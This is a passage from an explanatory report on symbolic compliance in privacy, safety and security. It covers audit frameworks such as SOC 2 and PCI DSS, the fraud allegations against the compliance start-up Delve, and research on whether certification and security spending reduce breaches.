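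In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) argues that the same thing is happening to privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires "privacy by design", which means considering users' privacy throughout the development of a product. Waldman thinks this requirement is so unclear that companies can largely choose what it means. Clearer rules often concern procedure, and a company can buy software that produces the necessary records. He concludes that training sessions, audits and paper trails are replacing privacy.

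He interviewed privacy staff, lawyers and engineers over 20 months, surveyed companies that sell compliance services, and attended industry conferences and webinars. Chief privacy officers often spoke of keeping users' trust. Many engineers had a narrower idea of privacy, centred on the choices a product offers users. They made privacy decisions case by case and often put speed and efficiency first. A sincere policy at head office could therefore have little effect on the product.

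Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had reached a more hopeful conclusion from their own interviews with chief privacy officers. Those officers regarded the law as a minimum, and several described themselves as stewards of other people's data. Both accounts may be accurate, because Bamberger and Mulligan chose people with reputations as leaders in the field, while Waldman also talked to engineers lower in the corporate hierarchy. Neither set of interviews can show how common empty compliance is.

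Waldman describes how state attorneys general have filled gaps in vague laws in favour of consumers, rather than leaving companies to decide what the laws mean. For example, a California statute said only that privacy policies must be "conspicuous", and the state's attorney general published specific recommendations on design and readability. Waldman believes that courts and regulators have not yet accepted symbolic compliance in privacy as fully as they have in employment law, and that they could still reverse the trend.

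### What an auditor can check

Outside audits don't necessarily solve the problem, because auditors need something they can check. Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that organisations make themselves auditable by producing suitable records, and that auditors often examine an organisation's system for controlling its work instead of the work itself. An auditor at the photo-sharing company could easily confirm that 200 forms have signatures dated before launch, but would struggle to judge whether a friend-suggestion feature is dangerous.

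Bromley and colleagues note that Power saw creating a department to manage outside audits as a sign of decoupling. Such a department can satisfy the auditors while engineers work as before. Audits can also spread too far into daily work, and employees may come to care about supplying the right information even when doing so doesn't improve performance or makes it worse.

Rae and Provan (2019) make a similar distinction for workplace injuries in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. "Safety work" is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, while the "safety of work" is the prevention of injury. Because prevention is so hard to measure, organizations substitute evidence that people did safety work. Rae and Provan's model has four kinds of safety work. This report adds the examples from a software company for comparison.

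| Kind | Purpose | At a work site | At a software company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social | Lets people show that they care | A "safety moment" at the start of a meeting | A chief executive's email for security awareness month |
| Demonstrated | Persuades outsiders that the work is safe | A method statement written for an inspector | Answers to a customer's security questionnaire |
| Administrative | Keeps the management system running | Compiling injury statistics | Updating a list of known risks |
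| Physical | Changes the tools, surroundings or task | Fitting a guard to a saw | Blocking calls from strangers by default |

An activity can change from one kind to another. The assessment of video calls led to a physical change, but most of the later forms only demonstrated safety to a possible regulator. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) mentioned a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product. They also explained why inspectors rely on such documents. At one water company, even managers had to phone the supervisor to locate a roadside repair crew, so no one could arrive unannounced to see how the crew normally worked.

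Strictly enforcing paperwork can hide danger. Provan said field workers at one company told him they reported only what they couldn't hide, such as broken equipment that the engineers would notice anyway.

Rae and Provan do not conclude that companies should abandon all safety work except physical changes. Safety work sometimes prevents injuries, though it is hard to show which meeting or document prevented them. A company that did none would also fail to convince customers and regulators that it was safe enough to operate. Rae and Provan's model doesn't measure how much of a company's safety work is useless, and Provan's later ethnography of safety professionals describes how they divide their time, not how many injuries they prevent.

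### Precise rules and broad standards

Legislators can try to prevent empty compliance by choosing between a precise rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and a broad standard, such as a duty to drive safely. Companies can comply with either without serving its purpose, though in different ways.

Precise rules encourage what the legal scholar Doreen McBarnet called creative compliance, obeying the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. She and Christopher Whelan studied British companies that wanted to keep debt out of their published accounts. A company had to include the debts of its subsidiaries, and the law defined a subsidiary by tests such as whether the company owned more than half of its shares. Advisers designed businesses that the company controlled in practice but that fell just outside the definition. The company could then leave those businesses' debts out of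 its accounts and mislead investors without breaking the rule.

Broad standards make this trick harder because a judge can look at the substance of an arrangement. But they also let companies interpret their duties in their own favour, as Edelman found with discrimination law. The photo-sharing company chose its own meaning for "reasonable steps", then turned that broad duty into precise questions on a form, which a manager could answer truthfully while missing the danger.

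Precise rules can produce less consistent decisions than broad ones. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite and his colleagues compared nursing-home inspections in Australia, which used 31 broad standards, with those in the United States, which used hundreds of specific ones. The Australian inspectors agreed with one another more. No American inspector could check everything on such a long list, so different inspectors concentrated on different items.

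Braithwaite concluded that precise rules work well for simple, stable activities, but that broad principles give more certainty where the activity is complex, conditions change and a lot of money is at stake. Much of the technology industry fits the second description. A broad duty may still not work there on its own, because a technology regulator would need access to the product and staff who understood it, whereas nursing-home inspectors could walk around the building and talk to residents.

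### When a symbolic promise becomes binding

A commitment that a company makes to look good can later restrict what it does. Meyer and Rowan themselves wrote that ceremony is not necessarily fraudulent. Employees who publicly commit to their organisation's image may work harder behind the scenes to save the organisation from embarrassment. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, also argues that managers' reinterpretation of a law is not always harmful.

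*Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment* (2012), by Patrick Haack and colleagues, examines the Equator Principles, under which banks promise to assess the social and environmental risks of large projects before financing them. Haack and colleagues argue that even a bank that signed mainly to protect its reputation could become more committed, because once its bankers had described it as responsible, campaigners and colleagues could use those words against it. Lars Thøger Christensen and colleagues (2013) argue more generally that announcing an ideal a company does not yet meet, which they call aspirational talk, can help it improve, and that critics who attack every shortfall may persuade companies to promise less.

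This mechanism depends on somebody noticing the promise and being able to embarrass the company. Campaigners can read a bank's public pledge but not the photo-sharing company's internal forms. It also helps if the promise is specific. In the research on American employers that Krieger and colleagues review, hiring and promotion targets for which a company had to answer to the government increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes had little effect.

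Making people follow a formal policy can be painful even when it succeeds. Tim Hallett (2010) observed an American elementary school where teachers had long run their classrooms largely as they liked, despite official rules on accountability. When a new principal began enforcing the rules, the teachers became distressed and fought back. A safety chief who reintroduced three-week assessments at the photo-sharing company could expect similar resistance from product managers who had planned their launches around a one-hour form.

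## How security certification works and where it fails

A company that sells software to other businesses has to persuade customers and regulators that it is secure. Customers can't easily inspect its systems themselves, and the company wouldn't want hundreds of them doing so. Most customers therefore rely on an outside examiner and ask for a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate or, from businesses that handle payment cards, proof of compliance with PCI DSS.

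### SOC 2, ISO 27001 and PCI DSS

In a System and Organization Controls (SOC) examination, certified public accountants evaluate the controls that a company, such as a cloud provider or payroll processor, has over its customers' data (Journal of Accountancy, 2026). The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules. SOC 2 has criteria for security, availability, processing integrity (whether a system handles data correctly), confidentiality and privacy, but only the security criteria are required.

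A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the company's controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Customers tend to prefer Type II because almost any company can get its controls in order for a single date.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security risks. A company following it lists its risks, chooses controls to deal with them, and justifies leaving out any of the 93 controls in the standard's annex. PCI DSS, a standard created by the major card companies, is more precise. For example, it bans shops from keeping the security code printed on a card once the payment has gone through.

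| | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | PCI DSS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who usually asks for it | Business customers, mostly American | Business customers, especially outside the US | Card companies, through the bank that handles a shop's payments |
| Who examines the company | A licensed accounting firm | A certification body | An assessor for the largest merchants; most small ones assess themselves |
| What the examiner checks | Controls the company wrote to meet general criteria | The company's system for finding and managing risks | Detailed rules for protecting card data |
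| What the company receives | A long report with the auditor's opinion | A three-year certificate, with yearly check-ups | A yearly statement of compliance |

Under all three, the company normally picks the outside examiner and pays the bill.

### One SOC 2 audit from scope to opinion

Suppose a company with 60 employees sells payroll software, and a bank will buy it only if the company has a SOC 2 Type II report. The company first decides what the audit will cover. It chooses to have the payroll application audited against only the security criteria, and leaves out an old reporting tool that holds copies of some customers' payroll data.

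The company then writes a description of its systems and a list of perhaps 80 controls. For the criterion on who can get into the systems, for example, it writes that it removes a departing employee's access within one working day. Its managers sign a statement that the description is accurate.

The audit covers January to June. The auditor asks for a list of everyone who left in those months, picks 5 of the 12 names, and compares each person's last day with the date their accounts were closed. One account stayed open for nine days after its owner left, which the auditor records as an exception. The auditor also picks 25 of the 1,000 software changes and checks whether a second engineer approved each one. The company says it had no security incidents, so the auditor can't test whether staff followed the plan for handling one, and has to state this in the report.

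Finally, the auditor decides whether the exceptions were serious enough to mean that the company failed to meet a criterion. Nobody had used the account that stayed open, so the auditor gives a clean opinion and lists the exception later in the report. If ten former employees had kept their access, the auditor might have given a qualified opinion, meaning that the company fell short in a particular respect.

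The company may write the description and the controls, but the auditor has to design the tests and write up the results independently. If the auditor simply signed someone else's conclusions, the audit would provide no more assurance than the company's own word.

The bank now has an accountant's opinion that certain controls worked for six months, but it doesn't know whether a skilled intruder could get in, whether the controls still worked in July, or anything about the reporting tool. Jeff Brown, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), said that a Type II report was never meant to guarantee security. Companies routinely call themselves "SOC 2 certified", but Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026) points out that the report isn't strictly a certification.

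### What an honest audit can miss

The company's choice of scope matters because attackers can ignore it. Someone who breaks into the old reporting tool gets real salaries and bank details, even though the clean opinion on the payroll application is still accurate. The company also chooses how demanding its controls are. AAFCPAs (2026), an accounting firm, warns that broadly written controls may be easy to pass but give little assurance. For example, a company can easily meet a control that says "We review access periodically." A promise that the head of engineering will check every administrator's account each quarter is much easier to break, but it is also much more useful to the bank.

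Much of the evidence consists of documents and screenshots. A screenshot of a laptop's settings may show that disk encryption was on when it was taken, but not whether it stayed on, or even whose laptop it was. Sampling can also miss failures. If 5% of the payroll company's software changes had skipped the second engineer's approval, a sample of 25 would have about a 28% chance of including none of them.

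A program that reads the settings of every laptop each day gives an auditor better evidence than a folder of screenshots. Problems arise when the company that makes the program also supplies the evidence, drafts the report and finds the auditor.

### Who pays and who reads

An auditor who finds many exceptions may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Professional rules and the risk of losing a licence discourage such leniency. A later section describes experiments on auditor independence that test how much it matters who pays the auditor.

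Referrals make the conflict worse because an auditor who upsets a software company that sends it hundreds of clients could lose most of its business, rather than a single fee. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) says that any arrangement limiting an auditor's ability to set the scope and timing, obtain evidence or report deficiencies can threaten independence. According to Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments*, the AICPA also found that some software companies' websites listed auditors who did not appear to be licensed accounting firms.

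Customers could put pressure on lax auditors by reading the reports carefully. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* says some organisations use SOC reports to decide whether to start or continue doing business with a supplier. But a purchasing department can just record that a report exists, and the evidence on how many do so is mostly anecdotal.

*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) is an anonymous exposé by customers of the compliance start-up Delve. The main writer's company found that quite a few large buyers never looked at its SOC 2 report. Others asked for its latest risk assessment and the results of a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in. The company had never had such a test, and it lost several deals. So a buyer who asks for the work behind a report can catch what the auditor missed, though this takes time that the report was supposed to save.

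### Privacy seals that attracted the wrong websites

If a certificate is easy to get, the companies with the most to hide may be the keenest to have it. Economists call this adverse selection. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2009) looked for it among websites that displayed privacy seals. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which charged websites up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on the sites' assessments of their own practices.

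Edelman compared the lists of certified sites with an independent measure of trustworthiness from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's automated systems signed up to websites with new email addresses, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed the sites' programs on test machines to check for spyware.

| Sites | Number | Number untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
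| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. About 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal.

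The TRUSTe sites still did worse when Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites that had sign-up forms or offered downloads. This makes it less likely that certified sites did worse only because they were more complicated and so had more ways to fail an automated test. He also found that TRUSTe had reviewed 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

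TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. These figures may well be right, but sites that made the changes could still have been worse than average. A better objection is that TRUSTe certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware. A site could bombard its users with email without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman replied that visitors took the seal as a sign of general good behaviour. He also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

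BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Its sites did better than average, but the difference could be chance, since three of the 287 failed and about seven would have failed at other sites' rate. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants. By the time Edelman published, it had closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

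A proper SOC 2 audit is far more demanding than TRUSTe's process was, so these results don't show that companies with SOC 2 reports are less secure than others. But the same pressure exists, because a company that would fail a strict audit has a good reason to look for an easy one, and the buyer may not be able to tell the two reports apart. The next section covers whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches.

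### The accusations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left MIT in 2023 to found Delve, which sells software for preparing for SOC 2 and similar audits. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that investors soon valued the company at $300 million. Delve also won a place at Y Combinator, a well-known start-up programme. It promised to use AI to get customers through these audits in days instead of months.

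In December 2025 an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of Delve's customers to say that the company had left a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. In a letter to customers a few days later, which DeepDelver reproduces, Kaushik confirmed that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports. He called the other claims false and assured customers that their reports were valid.

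Several customers compared notes and published their analysis under the name DeepDelver on 19 March 2026. They had 494 leaked SOC 2 reports. A sentence supposedly describing the company's own security software appeared in 493 of them, and an ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492.

Companies and auditors both use templates, so shared wording isn't damning by itself. The more serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before the auditors had seen any evidence. DeepDelver pointed to drafts that already contained the tests, their results and the auditor's final opinion, although the customer had not yet filled in a company description, a network diagram or a signature. Some drafts also contained strings such as "sdf", which someone had apparently typed into the spreadsheet to try out the system.

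DeepDelver also alleged that Delve offered customers invented evidence. The main writer's company accepted ready-made minutes for a board meeting that never happened, along with a standard list of ten risks. According to this account, Delve marked some employees as trained and their laptops as secure when they had done nothing. The company spent about four hours, plus two hours per employee, getting the report, and later spent more than 200 hours doing the work properly. The writer admits that the company knew some of its policies were untrue when it adopted them. Outsiders can't check any of this without knowing which company it was.

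One report in the leak described its company in detail and apparently accurately, but its tests and conclusions were the usual ones. Outside the leak, DeepDelver examined a different audit firm's report on the AI company Lovable and found that its tests looked specific to Lovable. So even on DeepDelver's evidence, not every auditor who worked with Delve's material signed a standard text. According to Infinity Compliance, Lovable said it was not a Delve customer.

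### Were there really no incidents?

The leak included 259 Type II reports. All of them contained a sentence saying that the auditor could not test the control for handling security incidents because the company had reported no incidents, and the same word was missing from that sentence in every report.

If each of the 259 companies independently had a 95% chance of getting through the period without an incident, the chance that all of them would do so would be 0.95^259, or about 1 in 590,000. With a 99% chance for each company, it would be about 7%, and with 99.9%, about 77%.

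The answer therefore depends heavily on how likely a company is to have no incidents to report in three months, which nobody knows. If a lost laptop or a stolen password counts as an incident, 95% seems high. But many of these companies were small start-ups, and a company that doesn't look for incidents will honestly report none. The files may also include duplicates and tests, so there could have been fewer than 259 companies. If there were 200, each with a 95% chance of having nothing to report, the chance that all of them would have nothing to report would still be about 1 in 28,500.

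According to the same 259 reports, no company had made significant changes to its people or their roles, and none had lost a customer. Companies commonly lose customers, and even if each one had a 90% chance of keeping all of its customers, the chance that every company did so would be about 1 in 700 billion. Together, the three statements make it very likely that somebody copied at least some of these answers without checking them.

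The arithmetic can't show who did the copying, whether anyone meant to deceive, or whether any particular company was insecure. The reports were also drafts, which an auditor could have corrected before signing. DeepDelver says it compared drafts with published final reports and found no differences in the text, and that in one case the only change was the auditor's digital signature. Much stronger proof would be a signed report stating that a named company had no incidents in a period when it is known to have had one.

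### Delve's denial and what followed

Delve denied the allegations. "We have never signed an audit report," it said in a statement quoted by Infinity Compliance (2026), adding that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final documents. IANS reports that Delve said the allegedly fake evidence consisted of standard templates and that customers could choose their own auditors. In a video on 3 April, the founders described the exposé as a "coordinated smear campaign" that used fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. They said it came from a malicious attacker, not a whistleblower.

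Some of this doesn't answer the main accusation. DeepDelver claimed that Delve wrote the reports the auditors signed, not that Delve signed them itself. Templates could explain why the companies' descriptions looked alike, but not why a draft contained test results before the customer had described its systems. Even if someone did obtain the files improperly, that wouldn't affect whether the audits were genuine.

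Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Kocalar described this as "parting ways", and Villpress' *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* (2026) reports that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, confirmed the split. WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software, reports in *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* that Delve offered its customers free new audits and that a class action naming Delve began in a federal court in California on 21 April. The lawsuit is private, no regulator or prosecutor appears to have publicly announced a case against Delve, and the fraud allegations remain unproven.

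In February 2026, before the exposé, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) reported accountants' fears that cheap, quick reports would discredit the whole service. In May, the AICPA warned the accountants who review other firms' work that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that reviewers who see signs of trouble, such as audits finished implausibly fast, may compare several reports, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the audits do not meet professional standards. The article does not name Delve.

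This is a sensible way to look for copying, because a reviewer who read only one of the leaked reports might have passed it. But firms in the programme are reviewed only once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). An auditor who started signing identical reports just after one review could sign hundreds before the next.

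## Whether compliance reduces breaches

An audit can confirm that a company's controls exist, but not that they prevent breaches. Ideally, researchers would test this by requiring a random half of companies to follow a standard and comparing the two halves a few years later. Regulators rarely allow this, so most studies compare companies that already differed in other ways. Prevented attacks also leave little trace. *Effects of Security Management* (Nagle, Ransbotham and Westerman, 2017) argues that companies therefore choose security measures from frameworks that describe good processes, and may end up with many measures that nobody has shown to work.

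Hospitals in the United States are easier to study than most organisations because the law makes them disclose breaches and a commercial database lists the security products they use.

### Two kinds of hospital

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, followed most American hospitals from 2005 to 2013. For each year, they recorded whether a hospital had a publicly reported breach and how many of about ten security technologies it used, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint readers. They expected some hospitals to be substantive adopters, which build new technology into daily work, and others to be symbolic adopters, which install it mainly to look responsible. In an article from the University of Alberta, Block compares symbolic adopters to homeowners who buy an alarm for the sticker and never turn it on.

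No database records which group each hospital belongs to, so the researchers inferred it with a growth mixture model. The model fits two curves showing how the chance of a breach changed over the years, whereas an ordinary model would fit one curve to all the hospitals. The software starts with two rough curves and uses each hospital's breach record to estimate how likely the hospital is to belong to each. It then redraws the curves, giving more weight in each to the hospitals more likely to belong to it, and repeats both steps until the curves barely change. A hospital with breaches in 2011, 2012 and 2013 would probably end up on a rising curve.

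Hospitals on the steeper curve were more likely to be old, small, for-profit or religious, to belong to smaller hospital chains, and to use fewer innovative technologies. The researchers had predicted all of these traits for symbolic adopters, so they gave the group that name. They had also predicted, wrongly, that teaching hospitals would be symbolic adopters. Being for-profit multiplied the odds of belonging to the symbolic group by about 83, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 1,000.

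| Year | Hospitals in the data | Hospitals with a breach | Extra breach risk predicted for symbolic adopters (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 3,998 | 9 | 0.3 |
| 2006 | 4,071 | 202 | 1.5 |
| 2009 | 5,477 | 65 | 9.2 |
| 2011 | 5,613 | 135 | 20.2 |
| 2013 | 5,882 | 121 | 37.8 |

Only about 2% of all hospitals, or 121, had a breach in 2013. If symbolic adopters had at least a 37.8% chance of one, there were at most about 320 of them, or one hospital in 18, because a group that size would be expected to account for all 121. Either the symbolic group was small or the model overestimated its risk.

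The study's total of 938 breaches is much higher than the number of separate incidents. When a hospital chain had a breach, Angst and colleagues counted one for every hospital in the chain. Their reason was that most chains keep a shared index of patients.

### Did the technology help?

Neither group of hospitals clearly had fewer breaches when it used more security technology. Among substantive adopters, each additional technology was associated with about 46% higher odds of a breach in 2005, and the link did not clearly change afterwards. Among symbolic adopters, there was no clear link at first, but it worsened by about 6% a year. Angst and colleagues conclude that security investment works better for substantive adopters, but their figures support the more modest claim that these hospitals' risk levelled off after 2006 while the symbolic adopters' risk kept rising.

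Security software is unlikely to cause many breaches. Hospitals with more valuable data may buy more of it, and Angst and colleagues suggest that publicity about a new system may attract hackers. Hospitals with better monitoring may also find breaches that others miss, and the researchers cite an estimate that only one breach in ten is ever discovered. Their results barely changed when they tested whether hospitals were simply buying more technology after a breach.

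They also concluded that substantive adoption takes at least a year to show a benefit, because the two groups had similar risks in 2005 and symbolic adopters did worse from 2006. Block's explanation is that staff make mistakes while they learn a new system. This is plausible, but the model counts years from 2005, not from when each hospital installed a system. Only nine hospitals had a recorded breach in 2005, the first year of the public list the researchers used. They report that leaving out 2005 made no meaningful difference to the results, but it is the only year in which the two groups had similar risks.

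The study's main weakness is that the researchers did not observe symbolic adoption. They formed the groups from breach records, so a difference in breaches between them is expected. The only evidence that hospitals in the group with more breaches adopted technology for show is the kinds of hospital it contains, but a small, old hospital might have more breaches because it has outdated computers or too few security staff. To find out whether adoption was symbolic, someone would have to visit hospitals and check whether staff were using the technology.

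### Voluntary and required spending

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compares security investments that hospitals made before a breach with those made in response to one. It applies a Cox model, which estimates how a factor changes the rate at which an event occurs, to five years of data on 2,386 hospitals. Investing before a breach was associated with fewer security failures. *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data* (Johnson, 2013) adds that it was also more cost-effective.

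Sometimes a law requires hospitals to invest in security early. Kwon and Johnson found that early investment did less good when it came from outside pressure. This fits the idea that compliance-driven security is weaker, though hospitals that wait for a law may have been less capable to begin with. The required investment still had some benefit, and some of these hospitals might otherwise have spent nothing.

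Kwon and Johnson later studied a federal programme that paid hospitals for making "meaningful use" of electronic records, in *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018). To qualify, a hospital had to declare that it met a list of requirements, including a security risk assessment. Hospitals that made the declaration had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but did not improve further the next year. Accidental breaches by staff rose and later fell. They found no link between the declaration and deliberate breaches by insiders, perhaps because an employee who steals records often has permission to open them.

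### Flaws in the standards themselves

For *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues read three American standards line by line and asked what could go wrong at an organisation that did exactly what the text required. They found 148 security concerns and asked four specialists to review 49 of them.

| Standard | Requirements | Concerns found | Concerns reviewed | Concerns confirmed |
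| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal tax data (IRS Publication 1075) | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 |
| Electric grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 |

The tax standard included instructions for restoring data from a backup after an attack but none for checking the backup first, so technicians could reinstall the intruder's software. PCI DSS required assessors to do an extra check if a company used automated monitoring, so a company afraid of failing the check could avoid it by not monitoring. The specialist on the grid standard said the regulator fined companies even for problems they reported themselves, which gave them a reason not to look for problems.

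These findings describe weaknesses in documents rather than measured breaches. The grid specialist, who had helped write the standards, thought seven of the nine concerns were only plausible, partly because companion standards covered some of the gaps. New York City's cyber agency confirmed most of the concerns about tax data but already had its own protections against several of them. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes other organisations that add measures to fill gaps in the rules. The gaps therefore matter most at organisations that do only what an auditor will check. All four specialists had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists.

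Standards can also improve. The group writing the next version of PCI DSS accepted a recommendation from Stevens and colleagues to apply the standard's rules to a company's whole network, not just the part that holds card data.

### A fake shop that passed its security scans

Small online shops that assess themselves under PCI DSS must pay a company to scan their websites for weaknesses every three months. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested these scans by building a fake shop with 35 known flaws, 29 of which a scanner should have been able to detect from outside. They hired six scanning companies, fixed only what each one told them to fix, and repeated the scan until the shop passed.

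All six companies certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The strictest left 7 of the 29 flaws in place, and the most lenient left 25. Two of the six, including the most lenient, were not on the card industry's approved list. The four approved companies left between 7 and 18.

None of the six scans detected that an attacker could get in by typing database commands into the login form, a flaw that Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge is hard to detect from outside. But all six detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, and four of the companies certified the shop anyway, a failure that better technology would not fix.

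The researchers then ran a gentler scan on 1,203 real shops and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have made them fail. The most common, at 63% of the sites, was loading code from another website without checking it for tampering. More immediate dangers were rarer. About 14% did not force visitors onto an encrypted connection, 5% exposed a database to the internet, and none used the default database password.

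Rahaman and colleagues assumed that these shops had passed their official scans but did not confirm it. They also had no comparison group of shops that never had to be scanned, which might have been much worse. To satisfy the strictest scanner, they had to remove about three-quarters of the detectable flaws in their fake shop, which suggests that a scan can improve security a lot even if it certifies a shop that should fail.

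### Forced password changes

For years, many organisations made employees choose a new password every few months so that a thief could not use a stolen one for long. Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter tested this idea in 2010 with old passwords from more than 7,700 accounts at an American university that had required a change every three months. People often made small, predictable changes, such as increasing a number at the end. For 17% of the accounts, someone who knew an earlier password could guess the next one in fewer than five attempts.

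In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology advised organisations to stop requiring routine password changes and to ask for a new password only when there was evidence that someone had stolen the old one. In 2025 it prohibited routine changes for organisations that follow its standard. But the edition of the tax standard that Stevens and colleagues examined still required agencies to set expiry dates for passwords. Stevens and colleagues cite research showing that such rules encourage people to write new passwords down near their desks, and conclude that the tax standard forced organisations into a worse decision than they might have made alone.

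### Phishing training at scale

The San Diego hospital's trial of phishing training is stronger evidence than the comparisons between hospitals because it assigned training at random. Each of the five groups started with about 3,950 employees. Ho and colleagues estimated that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5%, which is the 1.7-percentage-point difference described earlier.

A reduction of that size may hardly affect the chance of a break-in. If an attacker emails 50 employees and each independently has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 99.5%. If training cuts each employee's chance to 8.3%, the chance that at least one clicks is still 98.7%.

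The training also reached few people at a time, since only employees who clicked on a test email saw it, about 10% in a typical test. They completed the training in only 24% of sessions. But people who avoided one test email often fell for another, and by the eighth month 56% of all employees had clicked on at least one.

Among employees who received a page of written advice, the odds of clicking on a later email were 18.5% higher for each additional session they had completed. Employees who click frequently have more opportunities to complete the training, which may explain part of this. But Ho and colleagues describe an earlier trial with 14,000 employees of another organisation, in which the trained group clicked more often than the untrained one. They think laboratory studies gave better results because volunteers spent several minutes on the material, whereas employees at work wanted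 to get back to their tasks.

The trial measured clicks on test emails rather than breaches, and covered one hospital system. It doesn't show that every kind of training is useless.

### Insurance claims in the United Kingdom

The most impressive figures in favour of compliance come from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that certifies organisations with basic protections such as firewalls, up-to-date software and limits on administrator accounts. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a 2024 speech, the UK minister Feryal Clark said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim on their insurance, and described this as proof that the scheme improves security. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) gives an earlier figure of 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate.

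Using the same policy makes the comparison fairer, but organisations still chose whether to apply. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, just over 31,000 of the more than 5 million eligible organisations had a certificate. Many of those certified probably took security seriously already, so the difference may partly be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who joins the scheme rather than from what the scheme does.

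This selection effect can be large. Suppose careful companies have a 1% chance of making a claim each year, careless ones have a 10% chance, and certification changes neither chance. If 95% of certified companies and 20% of uncertified ones are careful, the average chance of a claim is 1.45% for certified companies and 8.2% for uncertified ones. Certified companies would then make 82% fewer claims on average.

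The full 92% is harder to explain by selection alone. Even if every certified company were careful and every other company careless, these figures would produce a difference of only 90%. Selection could account for the rest if careless companies were even riskier, but the scheme probably provides some real protection. Its requirements also seem sensible, since an attacker can't use an old software flaw against a company that has fixed it.

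Insurance claims are an imperfect measure of breaches too. Some certification companies include free insurance, and a customer who never asked for a policy may forget to claim on it. The evaluation's survey adds little evidence because it asked for opinions. CyberSmart reports that 80% of respondents agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack, but companies that have paid for a certificate are likely to think well of it.

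The government could get a much better answer by offering free certification to a random selection of small companies and comparing their later breaches with those of companies that were not selected.

### When a minimum standard helps

A minimum standard is most useful to organisations that would otherwise fall short of it. Kroll's *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution* describes research by Kwon and Johnson in which complying with health-privacy law improved the protection of patient data at the worst hospitals. Hospitals that kept a security plan and updated it regularly got far more from their spending. *The Roles of IT Strategies and Security Investments* (Li, Yoo and Kettinger, 2021) found that security investment was associated with fewer breaches at hospitals that had digitised little of their work, but with more at highly digitised ones. Better detection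 may explain some of the increase, but a complicated network also has more weaknesses that a standard list of products won't cover.

The effect of compliance also depends on the type of attack. Many criminals scan the internet for known flaws and exposed databases, and a rule can specify exactly how to fix or secure these. A patient intruder targeting a particular company can look for weaknesses the rule doesn't cover. Auditors certified the American retailer Target under PCI DSS in September 2013, and two months later it suffered a breach that exposed 40 million payment cards. One case can't show that the standard was useless, because nobody counts the breaches it prevented at other retailers.

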